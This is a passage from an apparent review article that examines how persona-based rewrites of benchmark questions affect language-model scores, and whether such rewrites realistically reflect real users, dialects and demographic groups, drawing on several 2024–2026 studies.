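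Truong and colleagues' results may have this problem, because they ranked the personas by average performance across the tasks and then used the same scores to report the gap between quarters of that ranking. They don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose the quarters.

Luck alone could produce a gap of about 3 points between quarters on DS-1000, compared with Qwen's gap of 6. This estimate assumes that a model answers 15% of the 1,000 problems correctly and that luck on one problem doesn't affect the next, so the standard deviation of its score is at most 1.1 points. On CosmosQA, which has 5,675 items, the same calculation gives a gap of about 1.5 points, compared with Qwen's 5.

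These estimates depend on how many items remained after filtering, which the paper doesn't report. If only half of the DS-1000 problems remained, luck could account for about 4 of the 6 points. But ranking by an average over three tasks reduces the role of luck in any one of them, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain a large part of it on DS-1000.

The problem is worse for the gap between the best and worst personas. For individual models, this gap ranged in relative terms from 27% to 55% on CoQA, 9% to 46% on CosmosQA and 43% to 80% on DS-1000. Among 1,200 equally good personas, we would expect the highest and lowest scores to be about 6.6 standard deviations apart by chance. For a model with 15% accuracy on DS-1000, that could be as much as 7.5 points, or half its score. The paper treats Gemma 3 1B as an outlier on this benchmark because it solved only about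 3% of the original problems, so a few extra errors are a large relative change.

To check whether luck explains the gap between the best and worst quarters, a tester can choose the quarters using half of the seed questions and measure the gap on the other half. If the differences were only luck, the gap on the second half would be close to zero.

### Ten models and one set of rewrites

Agreement between models is better evidence that the differences are real. If a persona's low score were due to chance, we wouldn't expect other models to score low on it too. Truong and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' scores across all 1,200 personas, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no relationship.

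| Benchmark | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.84 |
| DS-1000 | 0.44 |
| CosmosQA | 0.07 |

Chance can't be the main reason scores differ between personas on CoQA, and it is at most part of the reason on DS-1000. On CosmosQA, a persona's score with one model barely predicts its score with another. Qwen's 5-point gap between personas on CosmosQA is larger than chance should produce, so perhaps different models do worse with different personas. The gap could also come from the filtering, which left different personas with different sets of questions.

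The 14 consistently poor personas are also more than we would expect by chance. On each benchmark, between 7% and 20% of personas were in the worst quarter for at least six models. If results on the three benchmarks were independent, we would expect only one to four personas to meet that standard on all three. Ten personas on CoQA and three on DS-1000 were poor for all ten models.

Agreement between models helps to rule out luck, but it doesn't show whether scores fell because of the style or because the rewrites lost content. All ten models were given the same rewrites. If the rewriter drops a date, every model that needs the date will get the question wrong, and the models' scores will fall together just as they would if the style were hard to understand. A persona that leads the rewriter to drop details on one benchmark will probably do the same on the others.

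Persona rewrites may lose content because style and content are hard to change separately. Doan and colleagues observe that a smaller rewriter has more trouble preserving a complex request when it has to write informally. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a similar problem with answers. A model rewrote 15,705 pieces of advice, with instructions to change the register but keep the verdict and the stance. Only 36.5% were still judged to come from the same type of adviser. More than a third of the "Stoic" pieces, for example, became "Healers". These judgements may depend partly on tone, but the study concludes that the rewriting changed the stance as well as the register.

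Gemma 3 27B, one of the two rewriters, also had poor results. A model that can write in a style can presumably read it, so missing information explains its errors at least as well as unfamiliar wording does.

### Does simple prose hurt?

Truong and colleagues compared the writing of the best and worst personas. The best personas used more academic and technical language, with more nouns and more complex sentences. The worst used simpler sentences and hedged more, writing at about a middle-school reading level. They conclude that training has biased the models towards formal, standardised writing.

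Their figures for CoQA also include the original passages, which complicate this explanation.

| Feature | Best quarter | Worst quarter | Baseline rewrites | Original passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US school grade needed to read the text | 11.54 | 8.08 | 11.92 | 8.75 |
| Words per sentence | 19.80 | 17.27 | 20.08 | 17.89 |
| Nouns as a share of words | 29% | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| Hedging words per text | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 1.83 |

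The worst rewrites are close to the original CoQA passages in reading level, sentence length and share of nouns, though the originals contain even more hedging. The baseline rewrite is the unusual one, because asking for standard English raised the reading level by about three grades. The best personas produce rewrites that hardly differ from that baseline.

The scores don't suggest that eighth-grade prose is too hard for language models to understand. If it were, models should also do badly on the original passages. But cosine similarity on the original CoQA reaches about 0.35, according to the paper, compared with 0.14 for Qwen with the best personas, although the 0.35 may belong to a different model.

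There are at least three other explanations. Models may score especially well on formal text written by another model, which would raise the baseline. The rewriter may leave out more details when it writes simply. Simple rewrites may also use words that don't match the answer key.

The passage about Lucy's neighbour illustrates the last possibility. The original says the meal sometimes comes with "a kind of pancake". The rewrite changes this to "a flat bread thing", and the iPad to a tablet. If a question asked what sometimes comes with the meal, a model that had read the rewrite could correctly answer "flat bread" and lose credit because the answer key lists "pancake". The judge model might still accept the rewrite, since a pancake is a kind of flat bread. Baseline rewrites can have the same problem, but a rewriter trying to sound uneducated has more reason to avoid the original's precise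 words.

To test the effect of simple prose, a researcher could add a second baseline in standard English at an eighth-grade level, with no persona. If models did as well on it as on the formal baseline, reading level would not explain why the worst personas are difficult. The same readers could check both baselines for missing details.

### Age and gender in commonsense questions

Arora and colleagues used narrower personas and a task less prone to scoring problems. SocialIQA is a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday social situations, with three options per question. Llama 2 13B rewrote the situations for three age groups and three gender styles, including an ambiguous one. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, then answered the questions. The researchers counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model could not lose points for phrasing a correct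 answer unexpectedly.

They ran each test twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | Llama 2, no examples | Llama 2, two examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.88 | 62.42 | 66.37 | 71.44 |
| Young | 54.63 | 61.77 | 63.97 | 67.09 |
| Middle-aged | 57.72 | 64.68 | 65.50 | 68.88 |
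| Old | 56.75 | 63.05 | 65.45 | 68.16 |
| Male | 57.58 | 63.15 | 64.27 | 67.50 |
| Female | 56.80 | 63.66 | 63.76 | 69.03 |
| Ambiguous gender | 56.19 | 61.66 | 64.38 | 66.78 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. If a rewrite changed the result on 15% of the test's 1,954 questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 1.7 points. With no examples in the prompt, the young style's losses of 3.25 points for Llama 2 and 2.40 for Mistral are larger than that, but the middle-aged style's losses are not.

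Arora and colleagues did not include a baseline rewrite, so we can't tell from the original scores how much of a loss comes from style. The middle-aged versions are a rough substitute, because they are also rewrites and their style is the least marked. When the prompts included no examples, Llama 2 scored about 3.1 points lower on the young versions than on the middle-aged ones, and Mistral scored about 1.5 points lower.

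Two examples raised scores greatly, as the researchers emphasise, but they did not make both models more robust to rewording. With two examples, Llama 2 did better on most rewrites than on the originals. Mistral's loss on the young style grew from 2.40 points to 4.35, because the examples helped it more on the originals than on the rewrites.

The young style was also a caricature. The word "totally" appears 753 times in the young versions, and "buddy" or "buddies" appears 185 times in the male ones. In one young version, Alex "totally bailed on their stressful life" and headed to Mexico for "some serious chillaxation". If the original didn't mention stress, the rewriter added a motive, which matters because SocialIQA often asks about motives.

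The study offers mixed evidence that unfamiliar wording caused the losses. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. GPT-2 had the highest perplexity on the young and ambiguous styles, which were also the two on which Llama 2 scored worst. But Llama 2, which wrote the rewrites, had lower perplexity on every set of them (19 to 34) than on the original questions (47). It still scored lower on every set than on the originals when given no examples.

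### Conversations with models of 2026

Newer tests let the simulated user do more than reword a question. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from 2026 on 806 tasks in six areas. In each conversation, another model played a user with a particular persona. The evaluated model saw the conversation and a public description of the task, but not the description of the persona. The researchers compared task scores, averaged over the 20 models, across personas in five of the areas.

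| Area | Gap between the best and worst user condition, in points |
|---|---|
| Health | 7.02 |
| Coding | 8.14 |
| Mathematics | 1.57 |
| Finance | 3.09 |
| Customer service | 8.98 |

Most of these gaps reflect how users continue the conversation more than how they word a question. In every area except mathematics, all users start with the same question and the same first reply, and differ only in what they do next. In the health conversations, all 20 models covered more of the relevant material with an informed, cooperative patient than with a private, hurried one, but the cooperative patient also volunteered more of the medical history. In finance, users without a persona stopped after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for users with one, and longer conversations gave the models more chances to earn credit.

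Mathematics is the closest of the five to a persona rewrite, because each simulated student also writes the opening message, and it has the smallest gap. This is encouraging, but many models scored above 90%, which leaves little room for a difference. The evaluated model also has the task description, so the student's wording may not be its only source of information about the problem.

The differences were larger on a set of 29 difficult proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 86.21% (25 correct) with the persona of a student who likes to explore through examples and 68.97% (20 correct) with one who prefers concise, independent work. On so few problems, chance alone could give the gap between two personas a standard deviation of up to about 11 points. With six personas and 20 models, there are 300 such gaps on these proofs alone, so one of 17 points is unremarkable.

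Other gaps are too large to be due to chance but have causes other than style. In customer service, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.70% of 132 tasks with self-doubting users and 71.97% with users who asked for reasons. Requests for reasons there could prompt a model to pass a case to a manager when the rules required closing it. Deng and colleagues warn that the largest gaps reveal vulnerabilities but don't estimate a typical persona effect, and that each persona combines several traits.

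### Rewritten requests to computer-use agents

The largest losses among 2026 models come from a test that lets the content of a request change when it is reworded. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as comparing products or sending an email. It uses 74 tasks from existing benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing 44 users: experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline. The simulated user puts the task in its own words and answers the agent's questions.

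Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 68.9% of the requirements when they received the original instructions and 44.1% when they received the users' own requests. Each model lost between 28% and 45% of its original score. Expert users got the best results, at 50.4%, and older users the worst, at 40.2%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of style, because there is no baseline rewrite and the simulated users may leave out requirements or add new ones. In one task, a simulated older user wanted to hire someone but asked to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent, MiniMax M3, stopped before sending the offer. The automatic check marked the task as failed because the original instruction was to send the offer, but the simulated user rated the agent five out of five.

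Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs in which a model did worse with a persona's request than with the original, and assigned each one main cause.

| Main cause | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user asked for but got it wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The user asked the agent to stop before the last step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
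| The agent ignored a requirement that the user mentioned | 2.1% |

At least 28% of these losses therefore came from changes to the request itself. For older users, unmentioned requirements accounted for 22.9% of losses, compared with 6.2% for experts.

The 59.9% includes ordinary mistakes as well as any that agents made because they misunderstood how people write. Each model tried each version of a task only once, and even with the original instructions it missed almost a third of the requirements. Some persona runs would therefore have scored lower than the original run by chance, and the breakdown excludes the runs that scored higher. The drop in the overall average doesn't have this problem, because it includes every run.

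More information about the user did not help much. When GPT-6 Astra was given the user's full profile, its score on information tasks fell slightly, and its small gain on tasks that required an action could have been due to chance. When it had to ask the user a question first, it scored 42.1% instead of 43.4%. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

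All nine models faced the same tasks and personas, so the test gives a fairer picture of how rankings can shift than a leaderboard on which only one model's score changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on the original instructions, with 73.4%, but seventh on requests from older users, with 36.0%.

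## Whether the rewrites resemble real users and dialects

Models score lower on persona rewrites, but this matters to real users only if they write somewhat like the rewrites. A claim that rewrites are realistic can mean three things:

- Plausible: a person could have written this message.
- Typical: people in the named group usually write like this in this situation.
- Representative: each way of writing is about as common in the set as it is among real users.

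The message "hey what temp does water boil at? sea level, in celsius pls" is plausible because many people could have typed it, but it may not be typical of retired shopkeepers. A test set in which every message looked like this one would also be unrepresentative, even if each message was plausible.

Plausibility, typicality and representativeness each need their own evidence. A tester can check whether rewrites are plausible by mixing them with real messages and asking people which are which. To check whether they are typical of a group, the tester needs messages that members of the group wrote in the same situation, and can then compare how often each feature occurs in the two sets. To check whether they are representative, the tester needs a large sample of real messages and has to decide whose messages to sample, because a bank's customers and the users of a homework site write differently.

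### Can people spot a rewrite?

Doan and colleagues asked AI experts to judge from the text alone whether a message came from a person or a language model. Half the messages were PersonaFactory rewrites, and the rest came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT.

| Source of the message | Judged human | Judged model-written |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaFactory rewrite | 26 | 18 |
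| Real user | 29 | 12 |

The raters were right in 47 of 85 cases, or 55%. With so few judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 65%, so the raters may have been guessing or may have had some ability. The whole study, which also produced the meaning ratings described earlier, had only 11 responses in nine languages. The Croatian rater called all nine messages human.

The question's "yes" option also described the text as both authentic and readable, which gave raters a reason to reject a clumsy message from a real person. No one verified that each WildChat message was written by a human, and users sometimes paste in text from a model.

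A live conversation is a harder test, because the judge can ask follow-up questions. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in a Finnish Turing test tried to tell people from a language model. Across 36 games, 17 of their final judgments were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. However, it is easier to pass as a Finnish speaker in general than as a particular kind of Finnish speaker.

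Other language models are no better than people at this task. Doan and colleagues gave the same messages to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models labeled between 83% and 89% of the rewrites as human, and their overall accuracy was between 50.5% and 57.4%. A tester therefore can't use judge models like these to confirm that rewrites are realistic.

### What a trained classifier finds

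A classifier trained on labelled examples does much better. Doan and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to distinguish real WildChat messages from PersonaFactory rewrites of the same messages. It was right 84.6% of the time, and it could not have relied on topic because each rewrite had the same topic as its original.

The classifier also reached 75.9% on paraphrases made without a persona. Most of what it detects therefore comes from having a model rewrite the message, and the persona adds almost nine points. Baseline rewrites in standard English presumably carry the same trace, which is another reason to compare persona rewrites with them as well as with the originals. A difference that a classifier can detect may still have no effect on the evaluated model.

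Rewriting has the opposite effect on model-written messages, making them harder to tell from real ones. A classifier using only style features could tell the two apart 91.3% of the time before rewriting and 76.2% afterwards. Only 0.5% of the model-written messages began with a lowercase letter, compared with 43% of their rewrites and 27% of real messages. Final punctuation was missing from 3% of the model-written messages, 47% of their rewrites and 55% of real messages.

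Benchmark questions tend to be tidy too, so persona rewriting may well bring their style closer to that of real users, but it can't make their content more realistic. Classifiers that could use the topic still separated the rewritten artificial messages from real ones. Similarly, few teenagers would ask a DS-1000 programming question, even one reworded to sound as if a teenager wrote it.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models imitate particular people by writing one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. For each person, the prompt included a persona description that GPT-4o had written from 100 of that person's replies. A classifier could tell the models' replies from human ones at least 85% of the time.

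The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect, and lowered the classifier's accuracy to between 70% and 80%. Examples of the user's own writing helped a little. Persona descriptions didn't help, and in some cases made detection easier. The remaining differences were mainly in emotional tone, and toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms. This suggests that angry or rude users may be especially hard to imitate. Most of the models were small and all are now old, but the largest, with 70 billion parameters, was no more human-like than the others.

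Pagan and colleagues also found a trade-off between sounding human and matching a person's meaning. They generated 20 replies at a time and picked either the one hardest to detect as machine-written or the one closest in meaning to what the user actually wrote. The first method picked replies that were further from the user's meaning, and the second did not reliably pick replies that were harder to detect.

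Doan and colleagues say that PersonaFactory is on the fidelity side of this trade-off because it keeps the original request. The comparison is loose, because the models on social media had to predict what the user would say, whereas a rewriter is given the original. In PersonaFactory's own results for real messages, adding a persona made the rewrites easier to detect. In the comparison of persona descriptions, it also slightly lowered the share that kept the request, so these results don't look like a trade-off.

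### From a group label to a stereotype

If a persona specifies only that the user is a teenager, the rewriting model has to infer how teenagers write from its training data. That data includes text by teenagers, but also text about them, including jokes, fiction and complaints by adults. The features the model associates most strongly with teenagers will often be those that distinguish them from other people, whether or not most teenagers have them.

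A rewriter can pick up a true tendency and still produce a stereotype. Suppose 40% of teenagers and 20% of adults start their messages with a lowercase letter (these numbers are invented). A rewriter that uses lowercase starts for every teenager reflects a real difference between the groups, but it is wrong about 60% of teenagers. The 753 uses of "totally" in Arora and colleagues' young versions look like an example of this problem.

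One finding by Truong and colleagues fits this account. They looked for what the rewrites of the best- and worst-performing personas had in common. The common style nearly always came from the base persona, such as an occupation or hobby, for the best performers, but for the worst it came overwhelmingly from an added attribute, most often "less than high school-educated", "teenager" or "elderly". An elderly critic and an elderly taxi driver may therefore have sounded much alike. That shared style could be a stereotype, or elderly people might really share it, but nobody compared it with their writing.

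Some labels don't correspond to a single style. Konnelly and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the linguist Robert Podesva of a queer man who used falsetto as part of a "gay diva" persona among close friends. His style depended on his company as well as his identity. A rewriter given only the attribute "LGBTQ+" and a programming problem has no information about the social setting, so it can either ignore the attribute or use a cliché.

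A persona can avoid stereotypes and still be atypical of its group. In PersonaFactory, a judge model found more than trivial stereotyping in only 0.2% of the profiles, but the judge may share the stereotypes of the models that wrote them. The ban on quirks that would fit most people of a region, gender or education level prevents caricatures, but it also excludes habits that most members of the group really have.

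Truong and colleagues cite one encouraging result on imitating groups, a 2024 finding by Fröhling and colleagues that models given a race and political preferences rated the toxicity of texts much as similar people did. The result offers little support for persona rewrites, because rating texts the way a group would is a different skill from writing the way the group does.

### What remains of a fairness conclusion

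Truong and colleagues say that their personas don't represent how real groups write. They still claim that lower performance on some styles "creates differential access to AI capabilities across user populations", and they advise choosing a model with its intended users in mind. The disclaimer removes much of the support for these conclusions.

The low scores for personas with less than a high school education mean that people with little schooling get worse answers only if those people use the features that caused the errors often enough to matter, and the model also fails on their own messages. The rewrites contain some features that may have caused the errors, such as simple sentences and hedging. A researcher could count these features in messages from people whose education is known, then test the model on those messages.

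Without that step, the score may mislead. If the rewriter wrongly makes people with little schooling sound vague, the evaluated model may lose points on the vague questions but still serve real users with little schooling well. The bias would then be in the rewriter, which matters if the rewriter model also answers questions from the public.

A good score is also inconclusive. Truong and colleagues say they asked the rewriter for correct American English. If it complied, the personas described as native speakers of Chinese and Spanish made none of the mistakes that real learners make, so a model could do well on those personas and still misread a learner's message.

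Evaluated models do especially badly on the styles that a rewriter associates with some disadvantaged groups. This result is a good reason to test with real members of those groups, but it doesn't measure how well the models serve them. Truong and colleagues describe their work as a foundation for studies with human subjects.

### Dialect labels and dialect writing

Dialect needs stricter evidence than casual typing does, because faulty dialect grammar can change what a message means, while too many emoji seldom do.

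The personas in PersonaFactory's published conversations have 13,714 distinct dialect labels, including several for Swiss German. A label is a few words, such as "Odesa surzhyk" or "Kansai-ben", and the language model that wrote the profile chose it freely. Doan and colleagues don't treat the labels as a validated list of dialects, and they didn't check whether the rewrites use the dialects named. For Swiss German, the translation prompt prohibits "accent caricatures", but the model may still have produced them.

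An error in a profile can carry through to the rewrite, as it did for the Welsh lecturer who wanted the LEGO story. In the profile, the lecturer signs off with "ta", described as Welsh for "thanks". "Ta" is informal British English, and the Welsh word is "diolch". The rewrite also begins with "ta, so can you", which thanks the assistant before it has done anything. Doan and colleagues list "ta" among the details the rewriter carried over from the profile. A judge that compares the rewrite with the profile would count this as successful style adoption, because the profile contains the same mistake.

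The same study did ask people whether a real speaker of the language might have written each message. They answered on a scale from 1 (implausible or a caricature) to 5 (fully plausible).

| Language | Ratings | Mean plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 4.80 |
| Ukrainian | 10 | 4.70 |
| German | 20 | 4.50 |
| Bulgarian | 16 | 3.81 |
| Serbian | 15 | 3.80 |
| Croatian | 14 | 3.64 |
| Bosnian | 20 | 3.40 |
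| Vietnamese | 24 | 3.21 |
| Greek | 18 | 2.00 |

Some of the differences between languages may come from the raters, as with the ratings of meaning. Still, a fifth of all ratings were 1 or 2, and the faults in the Greek messages included invented cultural details. Vietnamese rewrites got 4.00 for keeping the meaning but 3.21 for plausibility, so a rewrite can preserve a request and still sound wrong to a speaker of the language.

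These ratings by AI experts cover whole languages, so high marks for German don't show how well the rewrites match Bernese or Viennese. A proper test of dialect would need several local raters to judge a mix of rewrites and messages by local people, without knowing which were which. The raters should also mark individual features, because a sentence can use the dialect's words but break its grammar. Without such ratings, a tester who finds that a model did badly on text labelled as Bernese German can't conclude that it does badly on the real dialect. Having speakers of the dialect reword the questions avoids this problem.

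### Keeping to an assigned style

A rewriter can also follow its instructions closely without resembling any real user. Konnelly and colleagues compared adjectives and feature levels and found that how closely simulated customers keep to an assigned style depends heavily on the model.

The table gives averages over the five service agents. Separation is the fingerprint score for telling personas apart, and adherence is Kendall's tau between the specified and observed levels.

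| Simulating model | Separation, adjectives | Separation, levels | Adherence, adjectives | Adherence, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
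| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Chance separation in Konnelly and colleagues' design could be as low as 0.4, rather than the 0.5 they assume. Every persona went through the same five scenarios with each agent, so two conversations by the same persona never shared a scenario, but a fifth of pairs by different personas did. If sharing a scenario makes two conversations more alike, a model that plays every persona identically would score about 0.4. Gemma and Gemini 3.1 Pro score close to this. The other models separate the personas somewhat better than they appear to when compared with 0.5.

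Gemma's result is surprising because the same model adopted the persona's style in 69.2% of Doan and colleagues' rewrites with a full profile. Doan and colleagues put the profile and the message to restyle in the prompt, while Konnelly and colleagues gave the persona once and let the model write the whole conversation. The studies also measured style differently, one with a judge and the other with counts. Whatever the reason, a model that follows a style in one set-up may not follow it in another.

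The gains were largest for features that an assistant normally avoids, such as "lol" and words in capitals. Politeness hardly changed, because the models were already polite. Personas defined by what they leave out, such as the Busy Multitasker, still ranked lowest for separation with every model. PersonaFactory's rewriters had similar trouble with terse users.

Some of the improvement came from the rules that tell the model to stop sounding like an assistant. When the researchers removed these rules for GPT-5 mini, adherence fell from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 it reached with adjectives. The study was a small pilot, with five conversations per persona for each agent and type of description. Separation was higher for agents with longer conversations, so single questions would probably be harder to tell apart.

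Models also met their targets in unnatural ways, repeating "Thank you so much!" to show politeness and starting sentence after sentence with "um". A rewrite could contain the right amount of a feature but use it in a way no real person would.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, found a similar gap for personality. Models playing a character were more consistent with their own description of the character than with other people's view of it. The models played 75 celebrities and fictional characters, described their traits in character and then responded to situations. The responses correlated at 0.80 and 0.71 with the self-descriptions, depending on the type of question, but only at 0.57 and 0.52 with an online community's ratings of the characters.

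### Does the set match the mix of users?

A set of rewrites can misrepresent users even when each message looks plausible on its own. In PersonaFactory's collection, 97.3% of messages contain at most two chat markers, such as slang or an emoji. But greetings and emoji appear in too many messages, so the simulated users as a group are chattier than real ones.

Judge models' choices seem to reflect the same exaggerated idea of how people type. Doan and colleagues showed three judges 182 real English messages, each next to a rewrite, and asked which read more like something a real person had typed. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a choice only if it stayed the same.

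| Judge model | Chose the real message | Chose the rewrite | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.6% | 67.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.5% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 27.5% | 51.1% | 21.4% |

All three judges chose the rewrite more often than the real person's message. Greetings, slang, emoji, ellipses and repeated punctuation were several times as common in the rewrites as in the real messages. Doan and colleagues conclude that the judges were rewarding casual typing. When the rewriter received only the persona's background, without the writing habits, the judges chose the real message more often.

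The rewrites can also be compared with real users' messages on how much their style varies. Doan and colleagues measured this with a model that represents each message's style as a list of numbers, then calculated the average distance between messages. A higher average means more varied styles.

| Source of the seed messages | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (artificial) | 0.274 | 0.744 |
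| UltraChat (artificial) | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| WildChat (real users) | 0.857 | 0.737 |

Rewriting made the artificial messages much more varied and the real ones somewhat less varied. All three sources ended up between 0.74 and 0.80, which suggests that the personas and the rewriters affect the range of styles more than the seed messages do. Rewriting a benchmark written in one style would probably make it more varied, but it might still be less varied than real users' messages.

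According to Doan and colleagues, Kambhatla and colleagues found in 2025 that persona prompting alone produces only limited diversity. Truong and colleagues did get more varied wording than in the original benchmarks, with persona rewrites scoring 0.84 and the originals 0.75 on their measure of how rarely phrases recur. But this comparison doesn't show whether the rewrites cover the styles of real users.

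Rewrites can vary as much as real messages do without matching how particular groups write. Doan and colleagues compared rewrites with real messages across 162 country-language groups. Groups whose real users wrote more slang also tended to have more of it in the rewrites, with a rank correlation of 0.48. For lowercase starts and question marks, the correlation was only 0.24. For emoji it was about −0.3, so groups whose real users wrote more emoji tended to have fewer in the rewrites. The rewrites reflected some differences between languages but not those between countries that share a language. These personas are therefore unsuitable for comparing, say, Irish and Nigerian users of English.

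The average loss depends on how common each style is. Suppose a model loses 12 points on one difficult style and 1 point on everything else (again, invented numbers). If half the test messages are in the difficult style, the average loss is 6.5 points. If only 5% of real users write that way, the average loss across real users is about 1.6 points. Truong and colleagues gave each of their 12 attributes to the same number of personas, so their averages describe a population in which all 12 are equally common.

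### When an unrealistic rewrite still counts

The best defence of persona rewriting is that it can expose real failures even when the personas are unrealistic. A question reworded for a Glaswegian persona might be one that nobody from Glasgow would write, but that any competent reader of English would understand and answer correctly. If a model repeatedly gets it wrong but gets a plain version right, the model has a weakness regardless of who might have written the question. Truong and colleagues make this argument when they say that the variety of their rewrites can reveal potential failures.

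The defence holds only for rewrites that preserve the original question's meaning. The failure should also recur on other questions in the same style, because a search through 1,200 personas will find some wrong answers by chance.

When a model fails on a reworded question, the failure shows only that the model can go wrong on such wording. Estimating how often users run into the problem, and which groups run into it most, also requires knowing how common the wording is and who writes that way. If the rewrites caricature how people write, training a model on the failed ones may improve its score without helping anyone who uses it.

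The defence doesn't apply when a model answers the reworded questions correctly. A model that answers every question in a rewriter's version of Scots may still fail on the Scots that people write, because the rewriter may have left out the words and grammar that cause errors.

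## Persona rewrites compared with hand-written, rule-based and adversarial changes

Persona rewriting is one of several ways to change the wording of a benchmark question. People can rewrite questions by hand, software can apply the grammar rules of a dialect, and a language model can paraphrase without a persona. A program can also search for an adversarial perturbation, trying one small change after another until the evaluated model gives a wrong answer. This search estimates the model's worst-case performance, while the other methods estimate its average performance, each over a different set of wordings.

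### An average and a minimum

Let s(q, w) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly in wording w, and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(w) be the share of users who write in that way. For N questions:

average score = (1/N) × sum over all q of [sum over all w of p(w) × s(q, w)]

worst-case score = (1/N) × sum over all q of [smallest s(q, w) among the permitted w]

In this invented example, a model answers four questions in three wordings.

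| Question | Plain (70% of users) | Casual (20%) | Hedged (10%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | 0.8 | 0 |

The same 12 answers give an average score of 85% and a worst-case score of 25%.

The average depends on how common each wording is. If the three wordings were equally common, it would be 67%. In a persona test, the tester decides how many personas get each style, so the result is an average over an artificial population.

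The minimum score depends on which wordings the tester permits, not on how common they are. Adding a wording can lower the minimum but never raise it, so chance errors will reduce it as wordings are added, even if none is harder than the others. For example, if a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each wording right, it will get all 20 wordings right for only about 36% of questions. A search may also miss the worst wording, so the score it reports is an upper limit on the true minimum.

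Truong and colleagues report the score on the worst quarter of personas, which falls between the two. This score uses the same group of styles for every question, while the minimum uses the worst wording of each question separately. In the example, the worst single style scores 50%.

### Questions that people rewrite

People wrote robustness tests by hand before language models could do it for them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid of language abilities against types of test. The tester fills in the grid, and software helps to generate many test cases for each cell. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

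Persona rewriting is a form of CheckList's invariance test, in which the answer should stay the same. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) also describes minimum functionality tests, which are sets of simple examples of one behaviour, and directional expectation tests, which change the input in a way that should change the answer. If a question asks how long a journey takes on a train that leaves at 14:10 and is due at 16:45, adding that the train will arrive 20 minutes late should change the answer from 155 minutes to 175. Persona tests could include some questions like this, because a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test.

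ReDial is the most thorough set of hand-written dialect questions. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 programming, mathematics, logic and planning problems from seven benchmarks. Lin and colleagues published the current version in July 2025.

The writers had to make each problem sound natural in their dialect without changing its meaning. They could add filler words but could not change numbers, units, equations, names or code. People with a background in computer science rewrote the programming problems. The software disabled copy and paste, which made it harder for writers to have a language model do the work.

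Another speaker of the dialect then checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who don't speak it checked that the essential information was still there. Finally, GPT-4o judged each pair three times, and people reread any pair it rejected all three times. In one planning problem, "buy a fishing pole" became "Cop a fishing pole".

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024, all of them now old. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved without extra instructions on how to reason.

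| Model | Standard English | African American English | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | −11.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.7 | 52.9 | −6.8 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. It generally helped to tell the models to rephrase the question in standard English before answering, but their scores on the dialect versions were still lower than their ordinary scores on the originals.

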